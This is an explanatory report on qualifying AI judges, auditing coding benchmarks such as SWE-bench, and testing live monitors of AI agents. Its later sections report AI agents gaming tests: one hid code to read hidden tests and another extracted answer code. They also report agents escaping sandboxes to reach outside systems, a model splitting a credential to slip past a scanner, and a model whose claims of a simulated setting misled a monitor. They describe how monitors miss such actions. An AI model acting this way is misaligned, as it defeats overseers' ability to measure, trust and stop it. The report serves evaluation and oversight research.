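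With the error rates from Lin and colleagues' table, the judge would flag 22.2% of the answers from a model exactly at the 10% limit. If the judge labels 1,000 answers, the margin lowers the threshold to 18.6%. A model with 20% of its answers flagged therefore fails, even though its corrected estimate of 7.4% is below the limit.

Running the judge on more answers barely raises the threshold, which reaches 19.2% with 10,000 answers and 19.3% with an unlimited number. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from 314 harmless answers. If people labelled about 620 harmless answers and found the same rate, the threshold would reach 20%. Harmless answers don't help a team show that the miss rate is low, but the team may need more of them to correct a count.

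The test assumes that both sets are independent random samples of the same model's answers, that the judge is better than chance, and that the human labels are correct. A developer who validated the judge on last year's models violates the first assumption. Feng and colleagues also say that tasks on which people disagree, including safety judgements, remain a difficult case.

Feng and colleagues describe the 5% guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks as the samples grow, so the true rate of wrong certifications may be somewhat above 5% in a small test. The formula is least reliable when failures are rare. If the judge misses none of 20 harmful answers, the estimated $m$ and its uncertainty term are both zero, as if the judge were known never to miss a harmful answer. They suggest exact Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases.

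Is the judge worth using at all? The people who labelled the small set have already counted its harmful answers, and a tester could simply compare their count with the limit. Feng and colleagues show that, for large samples, adding the judge improves the chance of certifying a safe model only if

$$(1-m-f)^2 > \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2 m(1-m)}{p} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{1-p}\right].$$

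For Lin and colleagues' judge, the left side is 0.72. If the limit is 25% and the model's true harmful share is 20%, the right side is 0.55, so the judge helps. For a better model, with a limit of 10% and a true share of 5%, the right side is 2.19, so the judge only adds noise and the tester would do better to use the human labels alone. The judge would help in this second case only if its false-alarm rate fell below about 5%.

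#### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative is prediction-powered inference (PPI), a family of methods that combines a few human labels with many machine labels and does not need separate estimates of the miss rate and false-alarm rate. It calculates

$$\hat{R} = \hat{R}_M + \lambda(\hat{R}_J - \hat{R}'_J),$$

where $\hat{R}_M$ is the harmful share that people find in the small set, $\hat{R}'_J$ is the share that the judge flags in the same set, and $\hat{R}_J$ is the share that it flags in the large set.

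Suppose people find 8% of 500 answers harmful, while the judge flags 20% of the same answers and 22% of another 10,000. The judge's rates suggest that the small set was slightly milder than the large one. The estimate therefore adds the difference of 2 percentage points, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the human rate of 8%. This gives 10% with $\lambda$ at 1, 9% with $\lambda$ at 0.5, and 8% with $\lambda$ at 0. The original version of PPI fixes the weight at 1. A later version, PPI++, uses the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance, so a poor judge has little influence.

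Feng and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data, on two collections of toxic or hateful comments, and on answers from the chatbot Alpaca-7B. Every method held wrong certifications to about 5%. When the judge was good, their own test certified more of the models that deserved it than human labels alone did. PPI usually certified more still, and its advantage was clearest with poor judges. Neither matched an "oracle" version of the test in which the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly, which nobody does in practice. The models were small and are now old, but that matters less than usual because the comparison depends on error rates and sample sizes. It matters more that the main simulation used a limit of 25%, far above what a developer would accept for the most dangerous answers.

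They defend the weaker test because it shows how the judge errs, which is a good reason to measure both rates when qualifying a judge. For the release decision itself, PPI seems the better choice, and a team can do both calculations from the same human labels. One of their suggestions for closing the gap to the oracle is to put in prior knowledge, for example that a GPT-4 judge typically catches more than 80% of failures on similar tasks. This is less attractive for qualification, because in a safety role the catch rate is one of the things the test is supposed to establish.

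Their advice about choosing a judge applies to every method. A team that tries several judges should choose between them on one set of labelled answers and test the chosen one on another. If a team ran the 299-answer test on five prompts, each with a true miss rate of 1% and independent errors, at least one would pass by luck about 23% of the time. A team that can't get a second set can require 99% confidence for each prompt, which takes 459 harmful answers with no misses.

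### Where a pass mark should come from

None of these formulas explains why the pass mark should be 1% or the limit 10%. As Alloula and colleagues note, many teams avoid the question by reporting only agreement with people.

Human agreement can also supply the number. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies that used language models as judges in health care. Thirteen had no human validators, and the median among the other 36 was three. In response, they propose error limits for three tiers of clinical risk:

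| Tier | Use of the judge | Maximum error of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| A, low risk | Research and teaching, with no direct effect on patients | Below 30% |
| B, moderate risk | Support for clinical work, where a person must check the output | Below 10% |
| C, high risk | Output that may directly inform decisions about patients | Below 5% |

The 30% limit comes from disagreement between doctors. In HealthBench, the best agreement between physicians was an F1 score of 0.73, which leaves 0.27, and Li and colleagues rounded this up. They argue that an automated system should not add more uncertainty than good experts produce among themselves. One minus an F1 score is not really an error rate, so the figure is rough. The limits for the other tiers are tighter, but they are not derived from data or argument. Li and colleagues say that all three limits are preliminary and need calibration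 on real clinical tasks before anyone treats them as validated standards.

The limits sensibly apply to a whole chain of judges. If three judges check a document one after another and each is wrong 15% of the time, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.85^3$, or 39%, which is too high even for Tier A. A majority vote of three independent judges would be wrong 6.1% of the time. (The paper's figure of 5.7% omits cases where all three are wrong.) For judges from the same model family that share many of their errors, Li and colleagues estimate an error rate of 11.4%, which exceeds the Tier B limit.

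A single limit on all errors doesn't suit a release test well, though. The labelling tool in the opening example got 38 of 1,000 answers wrong, and this 3.8% error rate would pass Tier C even though the tool missed 20% of the harmful answers. Lin and colleagues' judge missed only 1.6% of the harmful answers, but it would fail Tier C because it got 46 of 500 answers wrong, or 9.2%. A developer worried about dangerous answers would prefer Lin and colleagues' judge. For its two higher tiers, MedJUDGE does require a separate test of whether a judge can tell minor errors from life-threatening ones, but it sets no pass mark for that test.

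Human disagreement is more useful as a check on the reference labels. If experts often disagree about which answers are harmful, a pass mark of 1% means little until they have a clearer policy. Human disagreement can't establish that an error rate is safe. If doctors disagree about a quarter of cases, their task may be hard, but their errors still harm patients.

Other pass marks are conventions. Commey suggests at least 100 test examples for an early system and, for software that retrieves documents, a recall of about 0.8 among the first five results. He calls both figures starting points and asks for larger samples and tighter intervals where the risk is higher. If ten of the 100 examples were harmful and the judge missed none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, so his caution is justified. MedJUDGE requires a judge's scores to vary by less than 5% when the order or format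 changes, which is also a convention. A conventional mark at least stops a team from choosing one after seeing the result. The 95% confidence level is a convention too, and a team could reasonably ask for 99% when a wrong acceptance would have very serious consequences.

The remaining approach is to work backwards from the harm the developer will tolerate, which leads to very different thresholds for different roles. Suppose a developer uses the judge only to estimate the share of answers that are harmful, and can accept a count up to 10% too low. Ignoring false alarms, the judge may then miss up to 10% of harmful answers. Showing this requires testing the judge on 29 harmful answers and finding no misses.

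Suppose the judge has to find every answer that would give real help with a weapon. The developer thinks a test might contain ten such answers and will accept a 1% chance of missing at least one. The miss rate can then be at most about 0.1%, since $1 - 0.999^{10}$ is about 1%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 2,995 expert-labelled answers of this kind with no misses. Few teams could assemble such a set, so this role needs a second safeguard. Loosening the threshold to fit the available sample would mean accepting a risk the developer had already judged too high.

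A weakness of this approach is that somebody has to judge how much harm is tolerable and defend that judgement. But any disagreement is then about harm, as it should be, and it is much easier to argue about whether a 1% chance of missing a weapons answer is acceptable than about whether a kappa of 0.8 is.

### Severity and uncertain cases

A miss rate counts a missed insult and a missed nerve-agent recipe equally. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how a judge's score could account for severity. In its example, language models assess a patient's risks before surgery at an imaginary clinic. One model summarises the risks as the anaesthetist, and others write their own summaries as specialists, such as a cardiologist. A judge compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100.

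Covering the specialist's risks is worth 30 points, and following critical safety rules is worth another 30. Correctness is worth 20, and the order of priorities and the recommended actions are worth 10 each. The judge also rates each disagreement as minor, moderate or major. If the summary breaks one critical rule, for example by leaving out that a dangerously high potassium level should delay surgery, it can get at most 40% of the points for critical rules.

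That penalty is too small on its own, because with full marks elsewhere the summary would still score 82, which the scheme grades as medium agreement. Clegg and colleagues therefore add a hard rule that a missed major item limits the total to 69, which is a low grade, and sends the case to a person. The rule is needed because in any weighted average, good performance on small matters can offset a failure on a large one.

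They openly acknowledge weaknesses in their scheme and report no error rates for it. The instructions tell the judge to "penalise" inaccuracies but don't specify by how much. The judge may not do the arithmetic it describes, so they want ordinary code to do the calculations where possible. They also want a written justification for every weight. The hardest case is when both models leave out the same fact. For example, a patient who once had the cancer drug bleomycin can suffer fatal lung damage from the high oxygen levels used in anaesthesia. If both the anaesthetist model and the specialist model miss the drug in the records, their summaries agree, the score stays high and nobody reviews the case.

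The simplest way to apply this to a judge of harmful answers is to set a separate pass mark for each severity level and require the judge to meet all of them. Each level then needs its own sample. If only 20 of Lin and colleagues' 186 harmful answers were severe and the judge caught all 20, its miss rate on severe answers could still be nearly 14%.

Sending uncertain cases to people can make a strict threshold easier to meet, but the team then has to test the judge and the review rule together. Suppose the judge misses 20 of 100 harmful answers, and a second judge disagrees with it on 12 of those 20. If people review every disagreement and decide correctly, the combined miss rate is 8%. The test also has to count how many harmless answers the rule sends to reviewers, because a system that meets the threshold when they review 50 cases a day may not meet it when they review 500.

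## Software test suites as graders of AI capability

Code looks easier to grade than a written answer, because a grader can run it and check what it does. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) grades code this way, using tests that programmers had written to protect their own projects.

Within a year, OpenAI was using SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous capabilities and decides on safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for the Medium level of risk from model autonomy.

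When a test suite grades AI capability, its two kinds of error have different consequences. Rejecting correct solutions is equivalent to a miss, because the model looks less capable than it is and the developer may leave out safeguards that it needs. Accepting wrong solutions is equivalent to a false alarm, because the model looks more capable than it is.

### From project test to grader

Jimenez and colleagues made their tasks in three steps:

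1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects on the website GitHub.
2. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests.
3. They ran the new tests before and after each change, and kept the change only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

This left 2,294 tasks. A model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its solution counts if the new tests pass and the tests that passed before still pass.

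The tests often reject good solutions that differ from the original one, although Jimenez and colleagues listed the freedom to write such solutions as an advantage. A programmer who adds a test to a pull request already has a fix, and wants to confirm that it works and to notice if somebody later breaks it. If the test fails on another good fix, a colleague can read the test and change it, but a model under evaluation can't see the test.

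In one task, a user had reported that the scikit-learn library ignored a setting called "copy". The project's programmers decided to retire the setting, and their test required a warning in the exact words they had agreed on in a discussion. A model would fail if it made the setting work, or if it retired the setting but worded the warning differently.

OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for problems such as tests that might reject valid solutions. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them reported a serious problem. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% in total. It selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. Part of the rise came from easier tasks, but scores also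 rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tests. It took the 138 problems that o3, one of its models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of 138:

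| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests enforce one way of writing the fix | 35.5% | The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the issue never mentions |
| The tests check for things the issue doesn't describe | 18.8% | The original change fixed three bugs, and the issue describes one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI's summary states that at least 59.4% of the problems have tests that reject correct solutions. The breakdown clearly supports this for the first two rows, which make up 54.3% of the problems.

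If the reviewers were right about the 82 flawed problems, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could improve by at most 2.7 percentage points.

The 59.4% flaw rate comes from 138 of the 500 problems and can't be assumed to hold for the rest. OpenAI chose those 138 because o3 kept failing them, and one reason a model keeps failing a problem is that its tests reject most correct solutions. o3 consistently solved the other 362, which is hard to do with such tests. If 5% of the 362 were flawed, the total would be about 100 of the 500, or 20%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that estimating the share for the whole benchmark requires a representative sample.

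*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) avoided the selection problem by having two judge models read all 500 tasks. It counted a task as flagged only if both judges concluded that some reasonable correct fix would fail the tests. They flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On tasks with known answers, the judges had caught 89% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimate of about 22.5%, though the known cases were clear ones and the judges may do worse on borderline tasks. A sample of failures can't represent the whole set, because the judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of 30 leading submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% had solved.

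Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier said it was confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted the original changes. Their acceptance is good evidence that a fix suited the project, but not that a different fix would pass the tests.

OpenAI also found that models from three developers could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests require an edit_only parameter, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django, a web framework, had added the parameter around version 4.1. A model can therefore pass an overly strict test from memory, so some of the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently may be flawed too.

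### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks that also takes its tests from the history of software projects. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of those tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

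An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each of these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the total). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the true share could be higher.

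A model can pass some tasks that are judged broken. A model that passed all the sound tasks and none of the 200 broken ones would score 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 56 of its passes were on tasks that OpenAI's own review had judged broken. Some of those tasks probably had tests weak enough for an incomplete solution to pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

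OpenAI ran both audits. It chose the problems, organised the reviews and sells models that these benchmarks rank, and those models look better if the tests are found to reject correct work. But the second audit also forced OpenAI to withdraw advice it had given five months earlier, and its finding means that a safety decision based on these scores could have underestimated a model's capability. Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, provide some outside support for the result. They flagged 35% of the same 731 tasks, though one of their judges is an OpenAI model and they had no Pro tasks known to be sound on which to measure false alarms.

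### Passing without solving the problem

Weak tests inflate scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. One of its functions couldn't handle missing values in two inputs, x and y. The test covered only cases where both values were missing and accepted an incorrect fix from an IBM coding agent.

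Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for such gaps throughout SWE-bench Verified. They wrote extra tests for code that the existing ones didn't reach, then generated plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing solutions from 30 leading agents and lowered the top score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

By contrast, Aggarwal and Hu found that loosening the overly strict tests would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each of 30 leading submissions, or up to 12 percentage points. A developer can't simply add the two corrections, because a solution that passes the loosened tests might fail the strengthened ones. But a score of about 79% evidently hides large errors in both directions, much as the judge's 18 false alarms and 20 misses nearly cancelled out in the opening example.

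A solution can also be correct without the model having worked it out. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. No extra test of the finished code could catch this, because the copied code works.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

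The same problem ruined a measurement meant to inform a judgement about catastrophic risk. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup (METR, 2026).

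METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Detected cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
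|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (attempt discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success credits the model for answers it got by cheating, and the resulting 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. All three figures also depend on METR noticing the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as a success in every row. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how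 often a model cheats.

If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold by the first method and above it by the other two. Choosing the scoring rule in advance, as METR did, doesn't make the result correct. A cautious developer would also decide in advance to treat the threshold as crossed when reasonable scoring rules put a model on different sides of it.

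METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure.

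### Checks before a safety threshold depends on a test suite

Nuclear engineers choose what to verify about an item by working out how it could fail. The faults in these benchmarks similarly suggest four checks.

The easiest check is to prove that each task can be solved, starting with the original fix. *SWT-Bench* (2024), which reuses the SWE-bench tasks, left out 311 of the 2,294 because the original fix caused errors or didn't reliably pass its own tests. Such failures can come from the setup, such as the wrong version of Python, rather than from the model. But the original fix and its tests come from the same pull request, so a pass shows only that they are consistent with each other. A skilled programmer solving the task from the issue text alone would be stronger evidence. In the task with three bugs, that programmer would have fixed the one in the issue and failed the tests for the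 other two. A demonstrated solution would also show that a task models haven't solved, such as the unsolved ones in the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, is hard rather than impossible.

The second check is to run the tests on several correct solutions that take different approaches. If a test rejects half of all correct solutions, one new solution will expose it half the time, and at least one of three independent solutions will expose it seven times in eight. This check would have caught the tests that required the function name get_annotation and the exact wording of the scikit-learn warning.

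Correct solutions that tests wrongly reject are easy to find among models' failed attempts, but people have to confirm that they are correct. Aggarwal and Hu took 2,186 failed attempts on flagged tasks and had a model loosen test requirements that the issue didn't specify. When they reran the attempts, 61% passed. They also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed attempts on those tasks then passed. Many of those appeared to be wrong solutions that the original tests had been right to reject.

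The labels also have to come from outside the test suite. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects correct and incorrect solutions to the same tasks, which is useful for assessing tests that AI systems write. But according to Wu and colleagues, it labels the solutions by running the benchmarks' official tests. A team can't use those labels to qualify the official tests, because any correct solution those tests reject would be labelled incorrect.

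A team also needs known wrong solutions. Some should be partial fixes, such as one that handles missing values only when both inputs lack them, which would have exposed the gap in the seaborn test. Others should deliberately try to read the hidden tests or answers, which might have revealed the openings that GPT-5.6 Sol used. Strengthened tests can also reject correct solutions. Wu and colleagues note that *SWE-ABS* found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the original fix. Those tests were revised or removed. After strengthening or revising tests, the team has to run the known correct solutions again.

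Finally, people need to review passes as well as failures. OpenAI's audit of Verified began with problems that o3 had failed, so it couldn't show how many of o3's passes came from wrong solutions. If reviewers read 59 randomly chosen passes and find none undeserved, the team can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all passes are undeserved. The reviewers also have to read the record of the model's work, because the finished code wouldn't reveal that a model had copied it from the project's history or remembered edit_only from training.

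Reviewers also need a definition of an undeserved pass. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the passing solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks by agents from mid-2024 to mid-to-late 2025, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents had no chance to revise their solutions after feedback, as a human programmer would, so METR did not conclude that they were incapable of better work. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, so a reviewer who failed every solution that a maintainer would reject could make a dangerous model look safe.

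## Language models as live monitors of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out a long task. A judge scores an answer after the model has finished, but a monitor may have to raise an alarm while there is still time to stop the agent. The monitor therefore needs an acceptance criterion for speed as well as for misses and false alarms. The agent can also react to the monitor, for example by trying another approach after an action is blocked.

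### OpenAI's expanded system

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already monitored some of its agents, but not every run that used tools. It described an expanded system in August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The system works in stages:

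1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it writes, at every token. They escalate anything suspicious.
2. Automated investigators read the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A case can pass through several investigators, each more sophisticated and expensive than the last.
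3. The system alerts people. OpenAI aims to do this within 30 minutes after the system brings concerning activity to the surface.
4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI requires this monitoring when a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For GPT-6 Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

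The first-stage classifiers are purpose-built and take input specific to one model, so a team that trains a new model has to test them again and probably retrain them. The August post doesn't name the models its investigators run on, but OpenAI's earlier monitor was a general-purpose model. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking read agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that this monitor reviewed tens of millions of interactions.

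OpenAI estimates that the expanded system uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than training it). The figure varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders can't work out how much compute monitoring uses across the company.

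Monitoring in stages also saves compute. Suppose the classifiers add 2% to the compute the agent uses, and a full investigation takes as much compute as the session it examines. Running the classifiers and investigating every session would then add 102%, while a budget of 20% would allow investigating 18% of sessions.

The drawback is that investigators never see sessions that the classifiers don't escalate. Suppose the classifiers escalate 98% of dangerous sessions and 2% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the investigators confirm 97% of the dangerous sessions they receive and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless ones. Together, the two stages catch $0.98 \times 0.97$, or about 95%, of dangerous sessions and flag $0.02 \times 0.05$, or 0.1%, of harmless ones. Even perfect investigators couldn't raise the catch rate above 98%.

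### The alarm load

At those combined rates, if ten of one million sessions are dangerous, the system catches nine or ten of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Reviewing the false alarms at half an hour each takes 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work for one person.

How quickly the sessions arrive also matters. If they arrive over 30 days, there are about 1.4 alarms an hour, and one reviewer on duty around the clock would be busy about 70% of the time. But if the alarms arrive at random and every review takes exactly half an hour, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 34 minutes before the reviewer opens an alarm, so a 30-minute limit would often expire first. If all the sessions took place on one day, at least 21 people would have to be reviewing alarms at any time.

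If a stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and the catch rate to 80%, reviewers would need only 50 hours, but the system would miss two dangerous sessions on average instead of one every other month.

OpenAI's rule for pausing applies only to the highest-priority alerts, so staff don't face a deadline on every alarm. But this gives whatever assigns the priority a safety role too, because a serious case marked low priority may wait in a queue. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI found several cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that its monitoring had not given all of them the expected severity. Some alerts were also misinterpreted because an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was treated as a sign that it hadn't got out, although its requests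 had reached outside services.

The 0.1% in the example is a rate per session. A monitor that checks individual actions needs a far lower rate, because a long session gives it many chances to be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action and independent errors, a harmless session of 2,000 actions would set off at least one alarm 86% of the time. A developer who publishes a false-alarm rate therefore has to specify whether it is per action, per session or per some other unit.

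### From alarm to stop

In one of the September cases, an agent in training got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on September 20. Monitoring detected this about 15 minutes later, and a person began to review it three minutes after that, Mediafax reports, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. If the alert had the highest priority, the 30-minute rule called for a pause about 45 minutes after the agent got out. The monitor detected the breach reasonably quickly, and most of the delay came after a person had started reviewing it.

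The team has to test the whole chain, from the dangerous action to the moment the agent stops, and set a maximum total time for passing. Testing the classifiers alone would not measure that time.

Even a chain that meets all of OpenAI's targets can be too slow, because the targets allow 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 for the decision. In an incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an agent published a malicious software package that was online for less than an hour. Anthropic says 15 outside systems installed it in that time.

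To prevent such an action, a monitor must check it before it happens. OpenAI's "auto-review" does this in Codex, its coding product. When an agent proposes an action that needs elevated permissions, another model reviews it and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. Anthropic's newer live monitors halt an evaluation or training run when the model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Automatic halts avoid the delay of waiting for a person to respond, but every false alarm then interrupts work.

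### Replaying a known incident

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

A replay feeds the record of an old incident to a new monitor. If the monitor raises no alarm, it is unfit to catch that kind of incident. An alarm shows that this version, with these settings, can recognise this pattern of activity. This is useful, particularly since a day's warning would leave plenty of time to act.

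But a monitor that flagged every session would also have paged the team more than a day early, so the result means little without the false-alarm rate on ordinary sessions at the same threshold. The August post gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate, though it says a later post will include more detail.

The developers also knew about the incident when they improved the monitor. OpenAI says that hindsight made its reviews of past runs better at finding this kind of behaviour. The improvement is sensible, but it makes the incident a poor test of how well the monitor would catch behaviour its developers had not already seen.

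An alert doesn't guarantee a response. About two weeks before the breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in the same kind of evaluation. Staff traced the activity to the agents but advised that the run didn't need to stop. The new rule for pausing addresses this weakness, but only a rehearsal with staff can test whether they follow it.

Flagging most dangerous actions is a very good result for a monitor that raises an alarm, since one flag in a run may be enough. The same result is less reassuring for a monitor that blocks actions, because any action it misses might do the damage. Auto-review normally checks only actions that need elevated permissions, so a replay that sent it every action would overstate the protection it gives.

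OpenAI used another kind of replay for an earlier monitor. After a model that could work for very long periods took unwanted actions, OpenAI paused internal use of it, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one case, the model got a credential past a security scanner by splitting it into fragments. OpenAI then built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable on its own.

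To test it, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and let the model run again. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. Unlike a saved record, this method can show how an agent reacts to a monitor. But OpenAI notes that the agent may not repeat the unwanted action. A run without an alarm may therefore have had nothing to catch, so the miss rate should include only runs in which the agent took an unwanted action.

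The severity of a miss can be debatable too. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have tried to stop every process it was allowed to stop on a machine. The command timed out and did no harm, but it could have been quite destructive. A team needs to decide before the test whether it will grade the attempt or the outcome.

### Anthropic's monitors on three incidents

Anthropic has published more detailed replay results. Its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking exercises that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of three incidents, each involving a different model:

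| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers, share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode, share of actions blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | About 1% | Flagged the incident, no share given | About 50% |

The hacking classifiers are purpose-built and end a session after a single flag, so they would have stopped all three. Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking evaluations because they flag so much of the legitimate work there. They are an excellent safeguard in another role but useless in this one, and a reader couldn't learn that from the replay alone.

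Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product, checks proposed actions and blocks those that break its rules. It did badly on the internal research model, possibly because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise and the monitor's instructions allowed those. When Anthropic resumed the Mythos 5 run after a block, the model often tried a similar action and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target and went back to gathering information. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have been broadly successful against both models, but it ran only a limited number of these tests.

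The offline monitor reads records afterwards. Its first stage is Claude Opus 4.8, a general model with written instructions, and a second stage filters the results. The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the three. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this claim as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

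Removing the reasoning every time can make the monitor miss harm. With the internal research model, the monitor detected the harm only because the model wrote about it, and flagged none of the actions or their results. A team could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and raise an alarm if either version flags something. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would also have produced most of the two versions' combined false alarms.

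Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch these behaviours. It built them after the incidents to detect this type of escape, so they have the same hindsight problem as OpenAI's system.

Developers could reduce that problem by exchanging records of incidents. For example, Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so another company could run its own investigators on it without first tuning them to that incident. This wouldn't test classifiers that need the model's internal activity, and one transcript isn't enough to establish a catch rate.

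### Searching 481 million transcripts

Live monitoring misses some incidents, so developers also search old records. OpenAI found out on August 11 that one of its agents had entered an Australian government health portal without authorisation on June 18.

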